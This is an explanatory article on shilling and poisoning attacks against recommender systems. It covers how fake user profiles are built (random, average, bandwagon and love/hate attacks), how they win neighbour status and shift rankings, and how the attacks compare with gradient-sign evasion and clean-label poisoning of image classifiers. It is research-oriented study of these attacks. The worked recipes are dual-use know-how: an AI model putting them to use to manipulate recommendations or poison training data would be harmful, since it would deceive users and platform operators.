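# Adversarial and Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems and Their Design Constraints

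## What is a recommender system, and how can it be attacked?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items, such as films, products or news stories, to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of many users and doesn't require any knowledge of the items themselves. People who agreed in the past tend to agree again, so if users with Ann's tastes loved a film she hasn't seen, it makes sense to show it to her.

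Recommender systems are vulnerable because anyone who can open an account can add to the record they rely on, where a paid-for opinion looks the same as an honest one. A publisher who wants a novel recommended more widely can open fifty accounts and praise it from each. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, called such accounts shills, and "shilling attack" is still a common name for an attack that injects fake user profiles. How much this helps the novel depends on how the recommender turns the record into a list.

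### From ratings to a list

The record is a table, the user-item matrix, with a row for each user, a column for each item, and an entry wherever that user has rated or used that item. Each row is a user profile, the list of one account's ratings, clicks or purchases. Most of the table is blank, and recommending is mostly predicting the missing entries. Lam and Riedl used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran at the University of Minnesota. The 999,799 ratings in their data filled about 4 percent of the cells for 7,463 users and 3,404 films.

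Explicit ratings are scores that users give deliberately, such as one to five stars. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the service records anyway, such as purchases or views. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), an attack paper, covers only implicit feedback because it is so prevalent in real services. For implicit feedback, the table holds a 1 for each interaction and a 0 for everything unknown. The user may never have come across an item marked 0, so a 0 is not a sign of dislike. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) made a similar point about web pages and concluded that an attacker on a site that learns from clicks can't enter ratings for a list of pages, and needs software that browses the site in a set pattern. The attacker also can't give a rival's product a one-star rating.

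A recommender system shows a user either a predicted rating for an item she has looked up or a top-K list, which contains the K items with the highest predicted scores. Online shops mostly show lists. The size of K matters because people stop reading. In the 137,991 MovieLens recommendation searches that Lam and Riedl analyzed, the median search ended within the first 40 films, and 79 percent ended within the first 80.

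### Three ways to predict a score

User-based neighbour methods look for the $k$ users most similar to Ann who have rated item $i$. These are her neighbours, and the prediction is an average of their ratings in which closer neighbours count for more:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{v \in N} s_{u,v}\, r_{v,i}}{\sum_{v \in N} s_{u,v}}$$

Here $u$ is Ann, $N$ is her set of neighbours, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, and $s_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the two users. Similarity is usually the correlation between their ratings, which is 1.0 when the ratings rise and fall together exactly. Lam and Riedl tested a slightly more refined version, with $k$ set to 20, that ignored anyone with a similarity below 0.1. Because some people give fives more readily than others, it averaged how far each neighbour's rating was above or below that neighbour's own mean, then added Ann's mean.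 It also reduced the similarity of users with few rated items in common.

Item-based neighbour methods turn the table on its side. The recommender compares columns, finds the items whose ratings across all users most resemble those of item $i$, and averages Ann's own ratings of those items:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}}$$

where $J$ is the set of similar items and $s_{i,j}$ the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. The two formulas look nearly alike, but they give an attacker very different openings, as Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, explained. An attacker writes whole rows of the table and only ever part of a column. A fake user can therefore be Ann's exact double, whereas the target item's column still contains every rating that genuine users gave it.

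Matrix factorisation does without neighbours. It describes each user by a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item by a list of the same length $q_i$, and it predicts the rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_{f=1}^{d} p_{u,f}\, q_{i,f}$$

Training adjusts these numbers until the products are close to the ratings already in the table. The $d$ entries have no assigned meaning, though one may end up tracking something like how violent a film is. A fake profile that rates item $i$ influences $q_i$, which is used to predict every user's rating of that item, so the attack can affect people who resemble none of the fake accounts. Many neural recommenders also score a user's numbers against an item's, but compute those numbers in more elaborate ways.

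### What attackers are after

A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from, while an evasion attack changes the input to a model that is already trained, for example by retouching a product photograph so that an image-based recommender ranks the product higher. Shilling is poisoning, because the fake profiles become rows of the table. When they take effect depends on the recommender under attack, called the victim model. A neighbour method computes recommendations almost directly from the table, so a fake row counts as soon as the service recomputes its similarities. A matrix factorisation model has to be retrained first, and *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) assumes that the attacker adds the fake accounts before the platform retrains.

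A push attack aims to get the target item recommended more often, and a nuke attack less often. Lam and Riedl listed another aim, damaging recommendations across the board until users stop trusting the service, which might benefit a competitor. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes these broader attacks to rival platforms and attacks on single items to individual sellers. An earlier survey from largely the same team, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), adds that an attacker may combine the two. *Spattack* (2025) ranks attacks on single items as more harmful in practice because a subtle bias may go unnoticed. That seems plausible, since an operator has a reason to investigate when all of a service's suggestions turn bad.

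Most research deals with pushing. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the usual reason, that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. This is true of a list with K places, because each item that enters displaces another. It works less well where the service displays a predicted rating beside each product, since pushing a product's rivals need not lower its own predicted rating. Nuking also has fewer possible targets. Before Lam and Riedl's attacks, their 22 target films together took up an average of 0.57 places in a user's top 40 under the user-based method, so for most users there was nothing to remove.

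### Inside a fake profile

Researchers divide the items in a fake profile into four parts, and papers from 2025 still use this division. The target item gets the highest rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Selected items appear in every fake profile to tie the target item to a chosen audience. Filler items vary between profiles and make them look ordinary. The rest of the catalogue stays unrated, as it does for real users.

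Mobasher and colleagues give the example of an author who has written a fantasy book for children and would much sooner reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. Two of her fake profiles might look like this (the ratings are invented):

| | Her book (target) | Harry Potter 1 (selected) | Harry Potter 2 (selected) | Cookbook | Thriller | Travel guide | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
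| Fake account A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Fake account B | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 4 | – | 3 |

Account A's filler items are the cookbook and the travel guide, and account B's are the thriller and the biography. A real user who already likes the two Harry Potter books is an in-segment user. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) uses this term for the people that selected items like these are meant to influence.

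Selected items are optional, and their purpose varies. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) describes them as a way to make fake accounts similar to as many normal users as possible, so an attacker would choose bestsellers. Some of the early hand-designed attacks had no selected items and filled in every rating by one rule. Filler items help disguise a fake profile, but they can also be necessary for it to influence recommendations. If a user-based recommender discounts users with few items in common, a fake profile with too little filler never becomes anyone's neighbour. Lam and Riedl avoided this problem by having every fake account rate every film on the site.

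The attack size is the number of fake profiles, often given as a share of real users, and the profile size is the number of items rated or clicked in one profile. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) treats both as the attacker's budget, since raising either can make the attack more effective but also more expensive.

### Measuring the effect

Prediction shift is the change in the predicted rating of the target item caused by the attack. Mobasher and colleagues average it over a set of users $U$:

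$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \left( \hat r'_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,i} \right)$$

where $\hat r'$ is the prediction after the attack and $\hat r$ the prediction before. A successful push gives a positive number and a successful nuke a negative one.

Take Ann again, and a recommender that uses two neighbours and the plain weighted average above. Her two nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, and both rated the target item 2, so her predicted rating is 2.0. Now a fake user appears who has copied Ann's ratings, which gives a similarity of 1.0, and who rates the target item 5. The fake user displaces the neighbour at 0.4. The prediction becomes

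$$\frac{1.0 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2}{1.0 + 0.5} = \frac{6}{1.5} = 4.0$$

for a prediction shift of 2.0. One account has turned an item that Ann would probably dislike into one that the service expects her to enjoy.

Whether she ever sees it is another matter. Suppose the service shows her ten items and the tenth has a predicted rating of 3.8. The target item now gets in. If the tenth item stands at 4.3, the same shift of 2.0 changes nothing on her screen. The hit ratio (HR@K) measures this directly, as the share of users who find the target item among their top K recommendations:

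$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}$$

with $H_{u,i}$ equal to 1 if item $i$ is in user $u$'s top K and 0 otherwise. It means little without the value from before the attack, and it depends on the choice of K and on which users are in $U$. An attack aimed at Harry Potter readers can have a high hit ratio among them and a low one over everybody.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In one of Lam and Riedl's experiments on the item-based method, 100 fake accounts raised the average prediction for the target films by only 0.069 stars, but the films appeared in top-40 lists more than three times as often as before. The increase looks so large partly because the films started from a very low base of 0.24 places per user. Still, the hit ratio or a similar measure is more useful for a service that shows lists. Systems that rely on implicit feedback have no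 star ratings to shift.

Ann's case is also easy because she has only two neighbours. If she had twenty, all with similarity 0.5 and a rating of 2, replacing one with a fake double would raise the prediction only to about 2.3, and it would take ten doubles to bring it back up to 4.0. Consulting more neighbours did not protect the system in Lam and Riedl's experiments, however, although a reviewer of their paper had thought it would. They repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20, found very small differences, and reported that the larger neighbourhood was if anything easier to attack. This is probably partly because only users who have rated an item can be neighbours for it. Eleven of the 22 target films had fewer than 100 genuine raters each, so 100 fake accounts outnumbered the genuine raters of those films whatever the value of $k$. New items also have few genuine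 ratings, and they are the items that sellers most want to push.

### Where the research began

Attacks on recommender systems have been an active research topic since 2002, according to *Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011). O'Mahony and his co-authors did the pioneering work between 2002 and 2004. *Collaborative recommendation* (O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, 2004) analysed mathematically how noise in the ratings affects collaborative filtering, attacked a user-based neighbour method with injected accounts, and showed that the attacker could move predictions both up and down. Lam and Riedl then tested whether the choice of method mattered and whether attacks affected recommendation lists as well as predicted ratings. Against the user-based method, adding 100 fake accounts, or 1.3 percent of the number of real users, raised the number of target films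 in the average user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. The same attack shifted predictions by 1.30 stars under the user-based method and 0.47 under the item-based one, and Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the latter. They also admitted that an operator could easily have caught their fake accounts, each of which had rated thousands of films. Their figures are therefore good evidence that the calculations are fragile, but much weaker evidence that the attack would work on a service whose staff watch for fake accounts.

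Few attackers have the access needed to copy Ann's ratings, and four limits shape what they can do instead. The first is knowledge, which is usually partial. *Spattack* argues that several published attacks unrealistically assume the complete interaction history, which real services seldom expose. The second is cost, which rises with every account and rating, so recent work tries to use very few. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that it could still raise an item's exposure with one fake account per 2,000 users. The third is the target group, because recommending an item to the wrong people is wasted effort and may even arouse suspicion, as in Lam and Riedl's example of a heavy metal album recommended to a devotee of classical music. The fourth is visibility, since fake profiles work only while the operator takes them for real users.

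## Why do attacks on classifiers not carry over directly?

Most research on fooling machine learning models concerns classifiers, which sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed set of classes. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, dates the first such attack on a deep neural network to 2013 and the arrival of these techniques in recommender research to 2017. Reusing the methods that worked on images mostly fails for evasion attacks on recommenders, but works rather better for poisoning.

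### The gradient-sign attack

Suppose an attacker has a photograph $x$ of a panda and a trained classifier that labels it correctly. The classifier's loss $L$ is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. To do this she computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$:

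$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. No pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, people can't see the difference. The attacker also has to clip any value that leaves the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary image file, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

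A linear classifier shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of four pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight and outputs "panda" if the total is above zero. With weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and pixel values (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7), the score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.5, so the output is "panda". The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8), and the score becomes 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.3, so the output is no longer "panda".

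The score fell by 0.8, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$, so the fall grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes no more than before. With 10,000 pixel values and the same average absolute weight of 2, a shift of 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, moves the score by 80. Ordinary scores would also be larger in a bigger picture, but the contributions to them partly cancel, whereas the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction. The effects of random noise also tend to cancel, so it does much less harm than a designed change of the same size.

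When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. They used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, too small to see, changed how GoogLeNet, a deep network, classified a colour photograph of a panda.

They believed that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts their explanation. The attack still works on deep networks, but the arithmetic above is exact only for linear ones.

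### Poisoning a classifier

An evasion attack requires control over the model's input, which an attacker may not have. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. She can't edit those emails, but she can write to people at the organisation that uses the filter and hope that her messages end up in its training data.

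In general, the attacker chooses poisoned examples $P$ so that a model trained on them together with the clean data $C$ makes the mistake she wants:

$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(C \cup P;\, \theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the attacker achieves her goal. This is a two-level optimisation problem, because testing any choice of $P$ requires training a model on it. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) trace the formulation back to at least 2012 and call an exact solution intractable for deep networks. Their approximation looks only two training steps ahead. It also averages over 24 models at different stages of training, because the attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the victim's training.

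In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label that a careful human reviewer would give it. Shafahi and colleagues start from an ordinary picture $b$, say of a dog, and a target picture $t$ of a fish, and look for a picture $p$ that minimises

$$\|f(p) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|p - b\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network's internal representation of a picture. The term with $f$ makes the poison resemble the fish as far as the network is concerned, and the term with $\beta$ keeps it looking like a dog to people. A network that then trains on $p$ with the correct label "dog" tends to call the fish a dog as well.

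They first kept the internal representation fixed and retrained only the last layer. One poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percent. These conditions favoured the attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could memorise all of them. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target, and succeeded at most 60 percent of the time.

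### What differs in a recommender

Now try the gradient-sign attack on Ann. An evasion attack would edit her profile shortly before the recommender produced her list. Only Ann can do that, or someone who has taken over her account, and Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, set that case aside as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. With matrix factorisation there isn't even anything to nudge. The input is a pair of identifiers, such as user 417 and film 92, and the model uses them only to look up $p_u$ and $q_i$. As Merra points out, changing the film's identifier just produces the score of a different film. (Recommenders that read product photographs or reviews do have inputs that an attacker can retouch.)

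The remaining option is to add new rows to the table. Their entries are whole stars, or 0s and 1s, so an attacker can't make a change as small as 0.007. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, considered gradient methods unsuitable for discrete data. Tang and colleagues still use one, temporarily allowing fractional entries and then converting them back to 0 or 1, because trying every possibility is infeasible. For 50 fake accounts and the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K, a small research dataset, there are $2^{84{,}100}$ ways to fill in the rows with 0s and 1s.

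Most of those ways would look absurd, because real users rate few of the available items. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* uses three datasets, and even the fullest, MovieLens 100K, has a ratings table that is 93.7 percent blank. The sparsest, a set of Amazon ratings of car products, is 99.62 percent blank, and its average user has rated about seven of the 1,835 items. The gradient-sign attack changes every pixel of an image slightly. The equivalent for a fake profile would be to rate every item, as Lam and Riedl's conspicuous accounts did.

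An attacker who injects fake profiles has no obvious way to measure how noticeable they are. When she alters a picture, she starts from an original and stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. A fake profile has no original, and an operator will compare it with thousands of real profiles, usually by statistics and not by eye. Zügner and colleagues had the same problem with graph classifiers, which label the nodes of a network, such as people in a social network, partly from the nodes they are linked to. They allowed only changes that preserved certain properties of the whole network, including the distribution of the number of links per node, which they checked with a statistical test. Defining such a property is much easier than justifying the choice, since the operator may be checking a different one.

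The output differs too. A classifier gives one label to one picture, and the attack either changes it or doesn't. A recommender gives every user a ranking, and the score that the target item has to beat is different in each. The model also changes in the meantime. A gradient-sign attack is aimed at fixed parameters and takes effect at once, whereas fake profiles have to survive retraining on whatever genuine data has arrived since the attacker designed them. Classifier poisoning also works through retraining, and it falls somewhere between the two on several other counts:

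| | Evading an image classifier | Clean-label poisoning of an image classifier | Shilling a collaborative filtering recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The picture to be classified | A few training pictures | New rows in the user-item table |
| Smallest possible change | One brightness step in one pixel | One brightness step in one pixel | One whole rating or click |
| How full the data is | Every pixel has a value | Every pixel has a value | Often 94 to over 99 percent blank |
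| Usual limit on the change | A maximum shift per pixel | Closeness to an ordinary picture, and the number of poisoned pictures | Number of accounts, ratings per account, likeness to real users |
| What the output depends on | The picture and fixed parameters | The picture and parameters learned from all training pictures | The user's own row and many other people's |
| When it takes effect | At once | After training | After the service recomputes similarities or retrains |
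| What counts as success | One wrong label | One wrong label, with other labels unaffected | The target item enters the lists of many users, or of a chosen group |

### Do recommenders need attacks of their own?

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* argued in 2020 that attacks on classifiers don't carry over directly to recommender systems because the data is correlated, the attacker can't see the model, and she usually has several goals at once. These difficulties are real, but they are less specific to recommenders than the paper suggests.

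According to the argument from correlation, Ann's list depends on many people's ratings, so an attacker needs many related fake ratings to change it, and these may disturb other users' lists and expose the attack. The paper contrasts this with the one-pixel attack on image classifiers, where changing one pixel in one picture can be enough. Lam and Riedl's attacks worked less well against the item-based method, which suggests that correlation can make a list harder to change.

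But the one-pixel attack is an evasion attack, while shilling is poisoning. The contrast is smaller with classifier poisoning, since Shafahi and colleagues also needed dozens of related pictures once they retrained the whole network. Their poisoned pictures still made up less than 0.1 percent of the training data, while the recommender paper injected 50 fake profiles, equal to roughly 5 percent of the number of real users. That gap is little guide to what a recommender attack requires, because the paper chose 5 percent to reveal differences between attack methods, and the IndirectAD attack mentioned earlier worked with far fewer accounts.

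Correlation also makes shilling possible. If Ann's list depended only on Ann's ratings, fake accounts couldn't affect it. Zügner and colleagues said the effect of links in graph classifiers was hard to foresee. Links might make predictions more robust, because each prediction draws on several nodes, or they might let a change to one node spread to many. Their attacks lowered accuracy significantly with only a few changes, although by default they assumed the attacker knew all the data. One version alters only nodes other than its target, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts to change how the system classifies an account he doesn't control. *GAIM* (2024) extends this idea by choosing which nodes to alter according to how many neighbours' labels they can influence.

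A shilling attacker is in much the same position, since she reaches Ann through other rows of the table. But the correlations that give her this access also spread her changes to other users, which makes it difficult to raise the target item for one group while leaving it where it is for everyone else.

Attackers outside recommendation also often target models they cannot inspect. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described it as already known that one altered picture often fools several classifiers with different designs and training data. Huang and colleagues prepared poisoned pictures on their own models, and these also worked against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that does not show customers how it trains classifiers. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, degraded the performance of three popular kinds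 of graph classifier without access to the model's parameters or predictions.

Attacks on recommenders are unusual in assuming that the attacker can see the training data but not the model. Shafahi and colleagues assume the reverse. Their attacker has never seen the training data but knows the model's parameters, because many developers start from the same few public networks. Tang and colleagues defend the recommender assumption by pointing to public ratings on Amazon, follows on Twitter and upvotes on Quora. These data are visible, but a shop also learns from purchases and page views, which outsiders can't see, so the objection in *Spattack* to attacks that need the full history still holds for such a service. These attacks should therefore be judged by the kind of service they are meant for.

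Tang and colleagues reviewed four earlier studies that computed fake profiles by optimisation, and all four had tested their attacks on the same model they used to prepare them. Tang and colleagues warned that results like these may not carry over to the realistic case, in which the attacker can't see the target model and prepares the attack on a different one.

The paper says that an attacker may want to promote her item, reach a particular group, hurt a competitor and stay hidden, and that pursuing all of these together can weaken each. Poisoners of classifiers have to compromise too. The retailer who poisons the spam filter wants it to block one competitor's emails and otherwise work normally, because a useless filter would alert the victim. The weight $\beta$ in the clean-label formula sets the same kind of compromise, between fooling the network and fooling a human reviewer. With recommenders,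 the goals also concern different people. The author of the children's fantasy book cares about Harry Potter readers and is indifferent to gardeners, and a single class label offers nothing comparable. This makes the compromise harder, but the difference is one of degree.

Tang and colleagues also write shilling as the same two-level problem given above for classifiers, with fake profiles as $P$ and real users' data as $C$. However, $L_{\text{adv}}$ now measures how high the target item scores for every real user, and $P$ may contain only a limited number of rows filled with 0s and 1s. Much of the difference between the two fields therefore lies in the constraints on what the attacker may write, how much of it, and what it has to resemble. The 2020 paper states that classifier attacks can't be used in shilling "at full power", which seems right, but it doesn't follow that recommenders need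 a separate theory of attack.

### Perturbing the model's own numbers

One part of a recommender does behave like a picture. The entries of $p_u$ and $q_i$ in matrix factorisation are continuous, so a very small change to them makes sense. He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, applied a close relative of the gradient-sign step to these vectors:

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}$$

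The change $\Delta$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components rather than only their signs, and $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the change to each user's or item's vector.

For example, let Ann's vector be (0.6, 0.8), film A's (0.5, 0.5) and film B's (0.4, 0.5). Film A scores 0.70 for Ann and film B scores 0.64. If film A's vector moves by 0.1 in the direction opposite to Ann's, it becomes (0.44, 0.42) and its score drops to 0.60, below film B's. If it instead moves by 0.1 at right angles to Ann's vector, to (0.58, 0.44), its score remains 0.70.

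He and colleagues found the same contrast at full scale. They trained a matrix factorisation model to score items a user had interacted with above those they hadn't, and measured its rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. On data from Gowalla, a location check-in service, random changes with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ lowered NDCG by 1.6 percent, while adversarial changes lowered it by 21.2 percent. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adversarial changes lowered NDCG by 55.4 percent but accuracy on the training examples by only 5.1 percent. They concluded that the model had overfitted its training data. Merra reports that, on listening data from the music service Last.fm, an adversarial change made in 25 smaller steps with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1 did more harm than one made in a single step with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

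No outsider can carry out this attack, because the vectors are stored on the operator's servers, and a person who could edit them could just as well edit the recommendations. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) use the method to test whether a small change could ruin a trained model. They suggest that such a change might come about innocently when new users or products join the service, and they state that the method doesn't model an intruder who changes parameters. Fake profiles also move the vectors, but only through retraining, which fits them to all the data. These experiments give no reason to expect that retraining would move the vectors in the worst possible direction. A 55 percent loss of NDCG therefore measures fragility and can't be compared with the hit ratio of a shilling attack.

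Only the model's owners can actually use the method, by adding such changes during training so that the finished model tolerates them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) refines this approach by adjusting the size of the change separately for each user as training proceeds.

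## How did the first hand-designed attacks work?

The first shilling attacks filled in fake profiles using rules simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet. Lam and Riedl tested two of these rules in 2004, and Bamshad Mobasher and Robin Burke's group at DePaul University studied several more over the next three years.

### Four rules

Lam and Riedl's random attack gives the target film five stars and draws every other rating from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, which match the ratings in their data as a whole. An attacker could estimate both numbers from a sample of ratings. The average attack instead centres each of these other ratings on that film's own mean, so a fake profile tends to rate well-liked films highly and disliked films poorly. This requires more knowledge, but MovieLens itself provided the averages.

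The DePaul group's bandwagon attack keeps the random attack's filler and adds a few bestsellers with top ratings. In most consumer markets, a small number of products collect most of the ratings, so a profile that includes them shares rated products with nearly every user. The group designed the love/hate attack for nuking. The table uses a scale of one to five stars and follows the group's definitions as set out in Williams (2006), *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*.

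| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | Target item | What the attacker must know | Why the profile gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random choice, rated around the overall mean | 5 to push, 1 to nuke | The overall mean and spread | It correlates with some users by chance |
| Average | None | Random choice, each rated around its own mean | 5 to push, 1 to nuke | The mean rating of each filler item | It agrees with general opinion, as most users do |
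| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, rated 5 | Random choice, rated around the overall mean | 5 | Which items are popular, and the overall mean | Most users have rated the bestsellers |
| Love/hate | None | Random choice, all rated 5 | 1 | Nothing | The target's rating is far below the profile's own mean |

*Recommender Systems* (O'Mahony et al., 2005) also found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain.

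Later researchers designed attacks around influential users and items. Seminario and Wilson (2015), in *Nuke 'Em Till They Go*, studied power-user attacks as a way to demote items. A power user strongly influences what the system recommends to others. Seminario used social network analysis to define power users as the central ones in a graph of relationships between users, and the attacker models her fake profiles on them. In a power-item attack, she fills the profiles with items that influence the predictions for many other items. Finding the central users or items takes far more data than finding the bestsellers.

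### How a fake profile becomes a neighbour

Under the user-based method, this correlation decides whether a fake profile becomes Ann's neighbour:

$$s_{u,v} = \frac{\sum_{i} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i} (r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)^2}}$$

The sums run over the items that both users have rated, and $\bar r_u$ is user $u$'s mean rating. An item raises the similarity if both users rate it above their own means, or both below.

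An average-attack profile does well because people broadly agree about which films are good. A random profile's expected correlation with Ann is zero, but it can become her neighbour by chance. If Ann has rated 100 films, her correlation with a set of random ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about one random profile in six will pass Lam and Riedl's similarity threshold of 0.1. An attacker with 100 fake accounts would therefore have about 16 candidates for the 20 places among Ann's neighbours, and an obscure film has few genuine raters to compete with them.

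Once a fake profile is one of Ann's neighbours, the gap between its rating of the target film and its own mean rating is factored into her prediction. A random or average profile has a mean near 3.6 and gives the target a 5, so it contributes +1.4. If all of Ann's neighbours for that film are fake and her own mean is 3.6, her predicted rating is 5.0.

The same arithmetic helps explain the love/hate attack. A profile with 50 filler items rated 5 and a target rated 1 has a mean of 4.92, so it contributes −3.92, compared with about −2.6 for a random profile that rates the target 1. Whether the profile becomes Ann's neighbour depends on how the recommender computes each user's mean. If it uses everything the user has rated, the profile correlates positively with Ann whenever she rated the shared filler items above her own average. If it uses only the shared items, the profile's ratings are all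 fives, so they have no variation and the correlation is undefined.

### Why the item-based method held up better

To compare columns, both research groups used the adjusted cosine similarity:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_{u} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)(r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{u} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{u} (r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)^2}}$$

Here the sums run over the users who have rated both items. Suppose 50 genuine users have rated both the target film and *Star Wars*, and each rated each film exactly one star above or below her own mean. If 20 of them rated the two films on the same side of their mean and 30 rated them on opposite sides, the similarity is (20 − 30)/50 = −0.2. Ten fake profiles, each with a mean of 3.6 and a 5 for both films, would each add 1.4², or 1.96, to the numerator and to both sums in the denominator. The similarity would rise to 9.6/69.6, or 0.14, well below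 the 1.0 that one fake double of Ann achieves under the user-based method.

Even making the two films perfectly similar gains the attacker less, because the item-based prediction averages Ann's own ratings of the films most similar to the target and doesn't include the fake five-star ratings. If Ann gave *Star Wars* a 3, making the target similar to *Star Wars* moves her prediction towards 3. Her prediction could reach 5.0 only if she had given five stars to every film in that average. I think this limit matters at least as much as the genuine ratings left in the column.

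The random attack achieves very little against a recommender that compares columns. Fake profiles rate any other film above its mean about as often as below, so over many profiles their contributions to the numerator cancel while the denominator keeps growing. The target's real similarities to other films fade, and its neighbours become more or less arbitrary. The average attack makes the target resemble well-liked films in general, but Burke and colleagues expected it to have little effect because the fake profiles add nearly constant values to each column. They argued that an attack has to make the target's ratings rise and fall with those of the films Ann likes. This idea led to the segment attack, which ties the target to the favourites of a chosen audience.

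### What the experiments found

Each of Lam and Riedl's fake accounts pushed or nuked all 22 target films at once. They reported how many of these films were in the average user's top 40, and dividing that number by 22 gives an average hit ratio:

| Push attack | Fake accounts | Prediction shift, user-based | HR@40, user-based | Prediction shift, item-based | HR@40, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
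| None | 0 | – | 2.6% | – | 1.1% |
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 21% | 0.03 | 2.7% |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 45% | 0.07 | 3.6% |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 36% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 52% | 0.47 | 2.4% |

Under the user-based method, 25 average-attack accounts, or 0.3 percent of the number of real users, put a target film in more than a third of all top-40 lists. This is hard to reconcile with Greg Linden's argument in *Attacking recommender systems* (2007) that spammers had less to gain from recommenders than from lists of the most popular items, because only users in the immediate neighbourhood see the result. His reasoning holds for an attack on Harry Potter readers, but the average and bandwagon attacks are designed to place fake accounts in almost everyone's neighbourhood.

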